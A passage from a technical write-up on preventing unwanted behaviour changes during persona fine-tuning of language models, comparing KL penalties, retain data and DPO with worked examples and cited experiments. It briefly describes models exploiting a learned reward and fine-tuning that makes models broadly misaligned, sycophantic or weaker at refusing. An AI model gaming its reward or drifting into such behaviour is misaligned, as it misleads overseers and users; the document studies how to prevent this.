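Halving the change in the example, to probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, reduces the first figure from 0.085 to 0.023, roughly a quarter of its original value. The penalty therefore shrinks faster than the change does. A tenth of the change on ten times as many prompts produces only about a tenth of the total penalty, so the penalty limits a few large shifts better than a slight shift everywhere. It also has no effect on the first update, because the model and its reference are still identical.

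### The two directions

The two directions gave similar values above because the change was moderate. They differ substantially when a token's probability falls to almost zero or rises from almost zero.

| Change | Reference | Fine-tuned | KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned) | KL(fine-tuned ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter distribution | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.092 |
| Third token nearly lost | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.380 | 0.116 |
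| Third token newly common | 0.7, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.380 |

Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned), weights each token by the reference model's probability. It is largest when the fine-tuned model stops producing something the reference model produced, such as the opening words of a refusal. Reverse KL, KL(fine-tuned ‖ reference), weights each token by the fine-tuned model's probability. It is largest when the fine-tuned model starts producing something the reference model would almost never have written, such as "goblin" in an answer about tax.

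*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) describes forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. A model trained with a reverse KL penalty can keep the reference's most common way of answering and drop the rarer ones while incurring little penalty, which tends to make its outputs less varied. For persona fine-tuning, this suggests that reverse KL is better at preventing new tics, while forward KL is better at preserving an occasional warning or clarifying question. Reverse KL is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, and some of the supervised experiments below also use it.

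### Tokens and whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the KL between two models' whole answers is the sum of the token-level KLs, averaged over answers that the first-named model would write. Small differences per token add up over a long answer. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a KL of 6 nats, so the fine-tuned model's answers are typically about 400 times as probable under that model as under the reference.

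In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small GPT-2 model to continue book passages in a positive tone, aiming for a KL of 8 nats. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the target averaged a third of a nat per token, far more than the shift in the three-token example. Penalty weights don't carry over between papers that sum the KL over tokens and papers that average it, because summing over a 300-token answer makes the same λ 300 times as strong.

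Comparing the models token by token on fixed text also misses how the fine-tuned model would continue after departing from that text, because both models predict each token from the same preceding words. If the fine-tuned model would have opened with a joke and the text doesn't, the penalty doesn't measure what the model would have written after the joke.

Sampling the answers from the fine-tuned model fixes this but leaves a subtler problem. A harmless-looking first word can lead to a very unusual answer, and a token-by-token gradient does not count the later divergence against that word. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe this as short-sighted and point to β-OPSD, a method that restores the missing later terms.

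### One training step

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a method for anchoring on separate prompts. They fine-tuned models on data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one setup, the data were reckless extreme-sports advice in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Their preservation set, about a fifth the size of the main training set, was 1,000 examples from No Robots, a general instruction dataset that showed neither trait.

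With a persona in place of those traits, each step goes as follows.

1. The trainer runs the model on a batch of persona examples and computes the cross-entropy on the answers.
2. It runs the model on a batch of preservation examples and keeps the full set of next-token probabilities at every answer token.
3. It runs the reference model on the same preservation batch, without computing gradients.
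4. It calculates the KL at each answer token, averages the results and multiplies by λ.
5. It adds the gradient of this penalty to the gradient of the persona loss and updates the weights once.

The two batches are independent and can differ in size. Riché and colleagues averaged the penalty over its own batch, so adding preservation examples improves coverage without making the penalty stronger. Shuffling more retain data into the training data increases both coverage and the strength of preservation.

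At each position, a model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Under forward KL, the gradient for each score is the fine-tuned model's probability minus the reference's, which is −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1 in the three-token example. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first token's score and lowers the other two until the two models' probabilities match. Cross-entropy works the same way, except that the target is 1 for the token in the example answer and 0 for every other token.

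The reference model has to stay frozen throughout training. If the developer periodically replaced it with the current model, the penalty would measure only the drift since the last replacement.

### Switching off the adapter

Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so the trainer has to hold a second copy of the model as the reference. For a model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each, the copy takes 16 gigabytes.

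LoRA removes the need for a separate copy of the reference model. An adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, where only A and B are trained, so the trainer can run the preservation batch once with BAx to get the fine-tuned model's outputs and once without it to get the reference model's. If an earlier stage of training also used an adapter and the developer wants to preserve its effects, that earlier adapter has to stay on in both runs.

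The extra forward pass still takes time. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* calls the overhead negligible, which seems like a slight understatement. In full fine-tuning, computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so running the reference model on every persona example adds about a third to the compute. A separate preservation batch a fifth the size of the persona batch would add 20% to the compute as ordinary retain data and about 27% with a KL penalty.

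Memory for the probabilities can be a bigger problem, and LoRA does not remove it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 2,048-token example produces about 262 million probabilities per model, which take up a gigabyte at four bytes each. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, computed the penalty over the full vocabulary and had to cut the number of examples processed at once on each GPU from four to one.

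Comparing only the probabilities of the token that appears in the text saves memory, but it fails for reverse KL on fixed text. The single-token version, log( p_new(token) / p_ref(token) ), estimates the KL only if the token was sampled from the fine-tuned model. On a preservation answer taken from a dataset, minimising it would make that answer less probable.

### Anchoring on the persona examples

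The simplest place to apply the penalty is the persona data themselves, because the developer then needs no other prompts. At every token of a persona answer, the model now has two targets, the in-character token and the reference model's probabilities. With forward KL, and considering one position on its own, the loss is lowest when

p_new = ( p_data + λ · p_ref ) / ( 1 + λ ),

where p_data is how often the persona data continue with each token at that point. Suppose the sarcastic answers always begin with "Oh", which the reference model would use 1% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the model's best probability for "Oh" is 91%. With λ = 1, it is about 50%. Reverse KL gives a different formula but sets up the same conflict. The trait consists of changed probabilities on these very prompts, so the penalty opposes it directly.

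*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* shows how severely a KL penalty can limit learning. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. The model solved 30% to 38% of the altered problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after training on the same data with a KL penalty.

Yet the penalty did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, which the original model also failed completely. This is possibly because the Faroese answers are phrases copied from a passage, which may already have been fairly probable under the reference model. The penalty's effect depends on how improbable the new answers are under the reference model, and a low starting score is only a rough guide to that. By this reasoning, a penalty on the persona data should weaken a pirate accent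 more than mild warmth.

Anchoring on the training data can still reduce spillover. Elcock and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics or programming and tested refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and a dozen other kinds of behaviour. They also trained two of the models with a KL penalty defined over the training prompts. A stronger penalty generally kept these behaviours closer to the original model's. It reduced improvements as well as damage, because KL measures how far the probabilities have moved, regardless of whether the behaviour got better or worse.

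### Anchoring on separate preservation prompts

If the penalty applies only to separate preservation prompts, no token has two conflicting targets. The model can in principle be fully sarcastic on the persona prompts and unchanged on the rest. The penalty affects the trait only because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

For a small change Δ in the weights, the penalty is approximately

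(λ/2) · Δᵀ F Δ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the model's probabilities on the preservation prompts. Some combinations alter them a great deal and are expensive. Others hardly alter them and are nearly free, so training can still use these to make the model more sarcastic on the persona prompts.

Suppose persona training could succeed by making the model flippant either everywhere or only about household matters. If the preservation set consists of legal and medical questions, the KL term penalizes only the first solution. If the set also contains questions about kettles and curtains, it penalizes both, and opposes the trait almost as directly as it would on the persona data. How much freedom the model still has to learn the trait depends on how differently it processes persona prompts and preservation prompts.

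Measuring the KL penalty on separate prompts suits containment, where the goal is to keep a trained behavior within its domain. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as preservation data. Of the seven methods they tested, a KL penalty on those examples and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the best trade-offs between learning the bad advice and staying aligned elsewhere.

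A KL penalty is less suitable when the developer wants the trait to appear everywhere. Riché and colleagues object that a KL penalty on diverse prompts limits generalisation indiscriminately. It looks strong in experiments like the medical one, where any spread beyond the training topic counts as failure. In their own setups, the wanted trait was also supposed to spread, and the KL penalty performed worst overall among the existing methods they compared, even with the best of three penalty weights chosen for each setup.

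### Anchoring on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is computed on an answer the model samples for a training prompt, rather than on a fixed answer. The trainer subtracts the penalty from the answer's reward, usually using the β · log(p_new / p_ref) term in InstructGPT's objective.

Here the single-token shortcut is valid because the fine-tuned model chose the tokens. In the three-token example, the log ratio is −0.336 for the first token, 0.405 for the second and 0.693 for the third. The model samples them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so the average is 0.092, the reverse KL calculated earlier. A single sample can be far from that average, and even negative.

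Elcock and colleagues used a less noisy estimator, k3, for their reinforcement-learning runs. With r = p_ref/p_new, it computes r − 1 − log r, which gives 0.064, 0.072 and 0.193 for the three tokens. The average is again 0.092, but none of the values is negative.

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is measured on text sampled from the model, including whatever follows an unexpected joke. When the reward favours in-character answers, the penalty directly opposes the trait, as it does on persona examples in supervised training. The penalty also covers only the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which is why InstructGPT could get worse at reading comprehension despite its penalty.

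In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty serves partly to stop the model from exploiting the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on people's comparisons of text samples, so its scores became unreliable for text unlike those samples. They also relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only style. A reward for sarcasm has the same weakness, since a string of sneering remarks might score well even if it were incoherent or off topic.

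*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes varying the KL penalty by token, making it heavier where the original model's predictions were more confident. This worked better than the standard penalty for models learning to add numbers longer than those they had trained on. It might also suit persona fine-tuning, since a model's predictions are often more confident about facts than about tone, but the experiment covered only arithmetic.

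### The reference model inside DPO

DPO starts from the same penalised reward. For a given β, the model that maximises it is

p_best(answer | prompt) = p_ref(answer | prompt) · exp( reward/β ) / Z(prompt),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β · log( p_best/p_ref ) + β · log Z(prompt).

Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO avoids this by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so that the Z terms cancel. The DPO loss then uses the difference between the two answers' log ratios, each multiplied by β. The KL penalty is implicit in this loss, so the trainer never computes a KL.

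The anchor is weaker than it looks because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities. With β = 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313 if the chosen answer's log probability rises by 5 nats and the rejected answer's falls by 5. It drops by the same amount if the chosen answer's log probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected answer's falls by 15.

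The reference term weakens the push towards a wider gap as the gap grows, but it never pulls the model back. The push falls to about half its initial strength when the gap reaches 10 nats and to about 1% at 50. A larger β makes it weaken sooner.

DPO compares the model with its reference only on the prompts and answers in the preference data. Suppose the data contains sarcastic and plain answers to household questions. If training on them also makes the model worse at refusing harmful requests, that decline doesn't affect the loss. *Beyond Reverse KL* replaces the reverse KL in the derivation with forward KL and other divergences, which changes the balance between reward and variety, but the resulting losses are still computed only on the answers in the dataset.

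A developer can partly close the gap by adding preference pairs for the preservation prompts, as Azarbal and colleagues did with their alignment data, or a separate KL penalty, as Maiya and colleagues did.

### Penalties on hidden activations

A penalty can compare the models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities, usually by squared distance. Evidence that this works is mixed. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tested LDIFS, which compares activations at every fifth layer on the fine-tuning data, and found almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any of the five penalty weights tested. Azarbal and colleagues applied a similar penalty at every layer but on separate alignment data. It looked promising in a model that became sycophantic after learning to calculate greatest common divisors, though results varied widely between runs.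 The choice of text may explain the difference, but the models and the unwanted behaviours also differed. Squared distance also treats all directions of change alike, even though a small shift in one direction can turn a refusal into compliance and a large shift in another may not change the output. A KL penalty on the outputs can also limit changes in the activations. In one of Elcock and colleagues' models, the internal separation associated with refusal shrank to 0.87 of its original size under a weak KL penalty, but only to 0.92 under stronger ones.

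### History

KL anchoring began with neural networks other than language models. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) wanted to teach an image classifier new categories after its original training images were no longer available. They recorded the probabilities that the original network gave to the old categories on the new images, then trained the network to keep giving those probabilities while it learned the new labels. Their loss was a cross-entropy against the recorded probabilities, which differs from forward KL only by a constant. Before computing it, they softened both the recorded and the current probabilities, turning 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so that the less likely categories counted for more.

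Li and Hoiem were therefore anchoring on the new training data, and they acknowledged that the new images might represent the old task poorly. The approach still worked well in their experiments. A-LTM, a nearly identical method developed at the same time, led to the opposite conclusion, that a developer has to keep the original data. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement to the choice of tasks, since they had moved from large datasets to small ones and A-LTM had moved from small to large.

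In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended the penalty to models that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, kept a frozen copy, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network the rules of music theory. The objective subtracted the reverse KL from the reward so that the network could learn the rules without losing what it had learned from real music. They also tried rewarding notes to which the frozen copy gave high probability, without the KL's entropy term, which rewards variety. The best policy under that objective always picks the single highest-scoring note.

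Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, with rewards learned from human judgements. As they let the model move further from the original, its reward rose and its text became less natural. Runs with the same β sometimes ended with very different KL values, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training. They raised it by up to 2% per step when the KL was above its target and lowered it when the KL was below.

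## Copying the reference model's answers or matching its probabilities

A developer can train the model with cross-entropy on answers to the preservation prompts, or apply a KL penalty to the same answers. The two methods push the weights in the same direction on average if the reference model wrote the answers, but they can have opposite effects if a person or another model did.

### When the two losses agree

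Suppose the developer samples an answer y to a preservation prompt from the reference model. Averaged over the answers it might give, the fine-tuned model's cross-entropy is

E[ −log p_new(y) ] = E[ log p_ref(y) − log p_new(y) ] + E[ −log p_ref(y) ] = KL(p_ref ‖ p_new) + H(p_ref).

The first step adds and subtracts log p_ref(y). H is the reference model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The reference model is frozen, so training can't change H. The two losses therefore differ by a constant and have the same gradient.

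In the earlier three-token example, the reference model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected cross-entropy is 0.887 nats and the reference model's entropy is 0.802 nats. The difference, 0.085 nats, is the forward KL.

The equality holds only if the developer samples from the reference model's actual probabilities, which means a temperature of 1 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the reference model would pick the three tokens 91%, 7% and 2% of the time. Cross-entropy training would move the model towards those figures, making the retained behaviour less varied. Discarding some of the answers, for example by keeping only the politest refusals, also changes the target. The equality applies to forward KL, so copying answers is not equivalent to the reverse KL penalty that is usual in reinforcement learning.

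### The noise in a sampled answer

The KL penalty uses the reference model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, while cross-entropy uses only the token that was sampled. In the three-token example, the KL gradient for the tokens' scores is −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1, while the cross-entropy gradient depends on which token was sampled.

| Sampled token | How often | Gradient for the three scores |
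|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 |
| Second | 20% | +0.5, −0.7, +0.2 |
| Third | 10% | +0.5, +0.3, −0.8 |
| Average | | −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 |

The average over draws is exactly the KL gradient, but 30% of draws move the first token's score the wrong way. The typical error has a length of 0.68, nearly three times the gradient's, so it takes about eight independent tokens to average the error down to the gradient's size. If the model had drifted only a tenth as far, it would take about 770.

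In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) derive the general rule that the expected squared error is 1 minus the sum of the squared reference probabilities, however far the model has moved. Even when the two models agree completely and the KL gradient is zero, each sampled token still moves the weights. The noise is greatest where the reference model has many plausible continuations, which probably includes much of what makes up tone.

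The same trick reduces noise in reinforcement learning, where the fine-tuned model writes the answers. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position. They prove that the new estimate is still correct on average and never has higher variance than the original. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the corresponding gradient made training more stable, and the resulting models more often had the best available trade-off between reward and KL.

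*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that sampling noise alone can do damage. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on its own answers to general chat prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1. In expectation this should leave the model unchanged, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, which then trains on the answers of a slightly different model.

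Thinking Machines uses on-policy distillation to restore behavior lost in fine-tuning. The model being trained writes new answers at each step, and the frozen original scores every token by reverse KL. In one test, training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 43% but cut its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. When chat answers written by the original Qwen3-8B made up 30% of the data, the two scores were 36% and 79%. A round of on-policy distillation after that raised them to 41% and 83%. The method suits repair after fine-tuning, but running it on general prompts after persona training would presumably also remove the trait from the model's answers to those prompts.

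### How much the choice matters

Shi and colleagues directly compared a loss that copies the reference model's answers with one that matches its probabilities. They fine-tuned three instruction-following models of about four billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs. The pairs stated facts from engineering documents or recent biomedical papers, giving six combinations of model and subject. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the median answer on IFEval from 190 words to 20.

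They then added one preservation example for every factual example, with a weight of 0.25. Most of the preservation examples were general instructions covering mathematics, code, translation and similar work. In the table, forgetting is the average drop on five general benchmarks, and learning is the rise in the share of new questions answered correctly.

| Preservation text | Loss | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
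|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new factual answers themselves | KL | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text generated without a prompt | KL | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Instructions, dataset's answers | Cross-entropy | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Instructions, original model's answers | Cross-entropy | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Instructions, original model's answers | KL | 2.4 | 15.5 |

When the models trained on the original model's answers, matching its full probabilities (KL) reduced forgetting by only 0.7 points more than copying the sampled tokens (cross-entropy). The gap was widest on a coding test, where the models lost 5.7 points with cross-entropy and 1.0 with KL. Each update included 32 preservation answers averaging about 340 tokens, or some 11,000 tokens, which may have been enough to average out most of the sampling noise. The gap should be larger with smaller batches. Copying answers also takes less compute,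 because the reference model doesn't have to run during training once it has written them.

Who wrote the answers made a bigger difference. Replacing the model's own answers with the dataset's, with the same prompts and loss, raised forgetting from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Shi and colleagues taught the model facts rather than a character, and they did not measure safety behaviour.

### Answers by another writer

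If the preservation answers follow a distribution d other than the reference model's, the expected cross-entropy becomes KL(d ‖ p_new) + H(d), which is lowest when p_new equals d. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while d gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. Before any fine-tuning, the expected gradient on the logits is already +0.6, 0 and −0.6, so training lowers the probability of the reference model's most likely token and raises that of its least likely.

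A KL penalty on the same text starts with a gradient of zero because its target at each position is the reference model's own probabilities, which the trained model initially matches. The text only determines where the two models are compared. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that the best solution under cross-entropy depends only on the distribution of the training data. In its simplified setting, replay prevents the complete loss of an old skill only if examples of that skill are included in the training data itself.

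In other experiments, too, answers that a model did not write itself preserved less of its original behavior. Thinking Machines found that chat answers from Qwen3-8B protected that model's chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* reports that mixing in ready-made answers from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, tended to make a model's answers less coherent, so the researchers also tried on-policy data.

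*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong post, describes fine-tuning several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts. The fine-tuned models' scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up, but some models became much worse at mathematics, which needs long reasoning. Qwen models declined in this way even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both far stronger, so imitation of a weak model doesn't fully explain the damage. How improbable the answers were under the model being trained only weakly predicted the damage.

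The post's explanation is that the student picks up the other model's way of reasoning and reasons badly in it. The student's mathematical ability had evidently survived, because a small amount of training on chat answers it had written before the fine-tuning usually restored its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the tests. In another run, half of the training examples were labeled as one mode and half as another, and the damage appeared only in the mode paired with the other model's answers.

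In one of the post's side experiments, which was similar to persona fine-tuning, the researchers used a system prompt to make each model talk like a pirate, then trained the model on its own answers without that prompt. The models lost little or no capability, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some of the pirate style. A persona dataset written by the model itself may therefore do less unintended damage than one written by a stronger teacher. The experiment tested only capabilities, so it doesn't show whether pirate training changed honesty or refusals.

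*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning on 23 mathematics datasets of equal length shifted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the KL from the trained model to the original. Larger shifts were associated with more forgetting (rank correlation of magnitude 0.85). Within a single dataset, self-generated solutions that caused only a small shift improved the model's mathematics and preserved its coding.

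### The medical-advice experiment

The difference between writers helps explain a result from Azarbal and colleagues that is otherwise puzzling. In their attempt to confine harmful advice to medicine in Qwen3-8B, with about 300 preservation examples, they compared seven methods:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty on the examples;
- a penalty on changes in the model's hidden activations on them;
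- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers;
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each medical update that lies along the gradient of the preservation examples;
- Safe LoRA, which projects the trained adapters onto a direction associated with safety training;
- O-LoRA, which learns the two kinds of data in separate subspaces of the weights.

A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100. The original model never scored below 80 on the general questions, so Azarbal and colleagues counted anything under 80 as misaligned.

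Plain mixing made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving the mixed-in examples extra weight improved alignment but weakened the medical behaviour that the training was meant to instil. The KL penalty and DPO did best, and the KL penalty's results improved further with longer training. Results varied little between runs. Azarbal and colleagues also cite an independent finding, on the same medical data, that a KL penalty works better than mixing.

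A reader questioned the size of the gap, arguing that if the reference model had written the 300 answers, the KL penalty should be equivalent to mixing in more of them. The reader also couldn't see how helpful and harmless answers could make a model less aligned.

The researchers replied that the reference model had not written the answers. Mixing therefore taught Qwen the patterns of that particular dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its own predictions on the same text. The answers came from a preference dataset, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the preferred ones were aligned only in comparison with the rejected ones. That might also explain why DPO did well, since its loss depends on the contrast between the two answers. They agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers sampled from the reference model.

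The experiment shows that KL beats cross-entropy on these 300 answers, but it did not test cross-entropy on the model's own answers. In the closest comparison, Shi and colleagues found that copying the model's own answers achieved nearly all of the KL penalty's benefit, but that was after training on facts. Mixing also did better in the medical experiment when Azarbal and colleagues used a more diverse safety dataset, so it had failed partly because the examples were too narrow.

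### Text from a bare start token

Both methods need text, which the model can also generate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues generated preservation text without prompts, because an instruction-tuned model learns to write answers but not users' questions, and nobody knows how to collect prompts that represent everything in its pretraining data. They gave the model only the marker that opens a document in pretraining and sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script, among other things.

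They first tested the two losses on a 205-million-parameter model they had trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. They fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with a weight of 10 on the preservation loss. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether applied to the original pretraining text or to self-generated text, and cross-entropy led to slightly more. LoRA without any preservation text learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

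Marek and colleagues next trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they substituted pretraining text from the open model OLMo 3 and compared it with text that Llama had generated. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

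The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Cross-entropy on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced Llama to learn a whole new distribution as well as Verilog, as expected from the derivation for other writers' answers. Cross-entropy on Llama's own text also did worse than KL, which they attribute to noisy gradients and a small batch.

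Multiple-choice tests barely measure how a model behaves in conversation. When Shi and colleagues applied a KL penalty to text generated from only a start token, MMLU fell by less than a point, but IFEval fell by 14.2 points. When they used instructions and the original model's answers instead, IFEval fell by 2.6 points. They borrowed only the sampling technique from *Forgetting in Language Models* and ran it with their own settings, so this doesn't contradict the Verilog result. But it suggests that a KL penalty on unprompted text does a poor job of preserving an assistant's conversational behavior, which persona fine-tuning is most likely to disturb.

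### Web text with a KL penalty

A developer can also apply the two losses to different text. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained with cross-entropy on ordinary web pages and applied a reverse KL penalty to the new task's data. They call the web pages approximate replay because the pages stand in for pretraining data the developer doesn't have.

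The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples per task. The five tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining differences between sentences and writing headlines. The table shows averages over tasks and models. Forgetting is the drop in scores across six general benchmarks. Learning is the gain in similarity to the correct answers, on a scale where the models scored about 81 before fine-tuning.

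| Web examples per task example | KL weight β | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

With three web examples per task example and a weak penalty, the models forgot less than a seventh as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and learned at least as well. A stronger penalty removed almost all forgetting without any web text, but the models learned somewhat less well.

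Adding one web example per task example doubles the compute, and adding three quadruples it. Riemer and colleagues estimate that the KL penalty adds 50% to the compute for full fine-tuning, counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass. They argue that LoRA removes nearly all of this overhead, though the reference model still needs its own forward pass.

In these experiments, cross-entropy on substitute text cut forgetting by about two thirds, while in the Verilog experiment it made forgetting worse. The models, tasks and tests all differ. One possible reason is that the Qwen models would otherwise have forgotten so much that even a crude method like training on ordinary text helped. The benchmarks also don't measure conversational quality, which fell when web text was added to the training data of the Gemma models that Wang and colleagues examined.

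Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated text, but couldn't get enough variety from the models for it to help much. A developer who copies the reference model's answers should therefore check them for near-duplicates. One way to ensure variety is to start from a broad list of real prompts, as Shi and colleagues did.

### Spare capacity

Good preservation text with the right loss can still fail if the model has no spare capacity to learn anything new. Marek and colleagues showed this with six-million-parameter models pretrained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish under a KL penalty without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. Under a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models never reached the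 target for Spanish.

Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although adding the KL penalty mattered more than size. This matters because developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, in some cases 60,000 tokens per parameter, to make them cheap to run. A persona probably takes up much less capacity than a language, so limited capacity may matter less for character training, but nobody in these studies measured that.

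Riemer and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. After ordinary fine-tuning, their 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 9.3 points and their 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9. They chose the learning rate from trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four models, so it may have been too high for the largest. Marek and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data, so their comparison is the fairer test of capacity, though their models were far smaller.

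### Learning rate

In further English-to-Spanish runs, Marek and colleagues found that a lower fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting, with or without a KL penalty, and that a high learning rate during pretraining also helped. Once the fine-tuning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps and produced an equally good model. With self-generated text in each batch, they could keep the fine-tuning rate high.

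The learning rate may also account for some of the harm that researchers attribute to training on answers the model didn't write. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran published comparisons in which SFT on such answers had caused far more forgetting than on-policy training. They used ordinary SFT at two settings to teach Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The setting with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, a different setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Their tests of earlier abilities included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks.

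These results concern who wrote the answers for the new task. Joshi and colleagues used no retain data, so the results don't show that answers from another source make good retain data. They are still a reason to be careful with large reported gains. Shi and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning at a single learning rate. A rate chosen for retention might have lost far less than 28 points, leaving a smaller loss for the preservation examples to prevent.

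Joshi and colleagues selected their settings by measuring performance on both the new task and the old abilities, which works only for abilities the developer thinks to measure. The on-policy method they compared with SFT also needed such tuning, but it worked across a wider range of settings. This is valuable in persona fine-tuning, where developers are bad at predicting which behaviours will change.

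## Which preservation prompts protect which behaviours

Retain data and KL penalties directly constrain the model's behaviour only on the preservation prompts. They protect other behaviour only when a weight change that would damage it would also change the model's answers to those prompts.

Preservation prompts usually come from pretraining text (such as web pages), general chat (such as questions about kettles), harmful requests (such as requests for malware), tests of particular traits (such as conversations in which the user is wrong about something), or material close to the persona's subject or setting. For a sarcastic assistant, this last kind might be household questions in a setting where the model should stay plain.

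### Pretraining text

Pretraining text covers knowledge and language, and a developer can collect it in large amounts without writing any prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses text the model had already seen for half of a 600-million-token training mix, partly to limit forgetting. But pretraining text contains few conversations with an assistant, which may be why Shi and colleagues found that a KL penalty on unprompted text preserved MMLU scores much better than instruction following.

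How well the replayed text matches the model's own pretraining data also matters. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models on legal or German text while replaying data from Nemotron's pretraining. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so the replayed data were only a substitute for the Qwen models.

The method decides during training what to replay. At each step it draws twice as many examples as it needs, half old text and half new. It scores an old example by how much its loss has risen since training began, and a new example by how far its loss exceeds that of a model already specialised in the new text. The model then trains on the top-scoring half. Replay starts near zero and grows as the model begins to forget. In the German run with Nemotron, the method drew the kinds of text most vulnerable to forgetting up to 2.1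 times as often as their share of the pool would predict.

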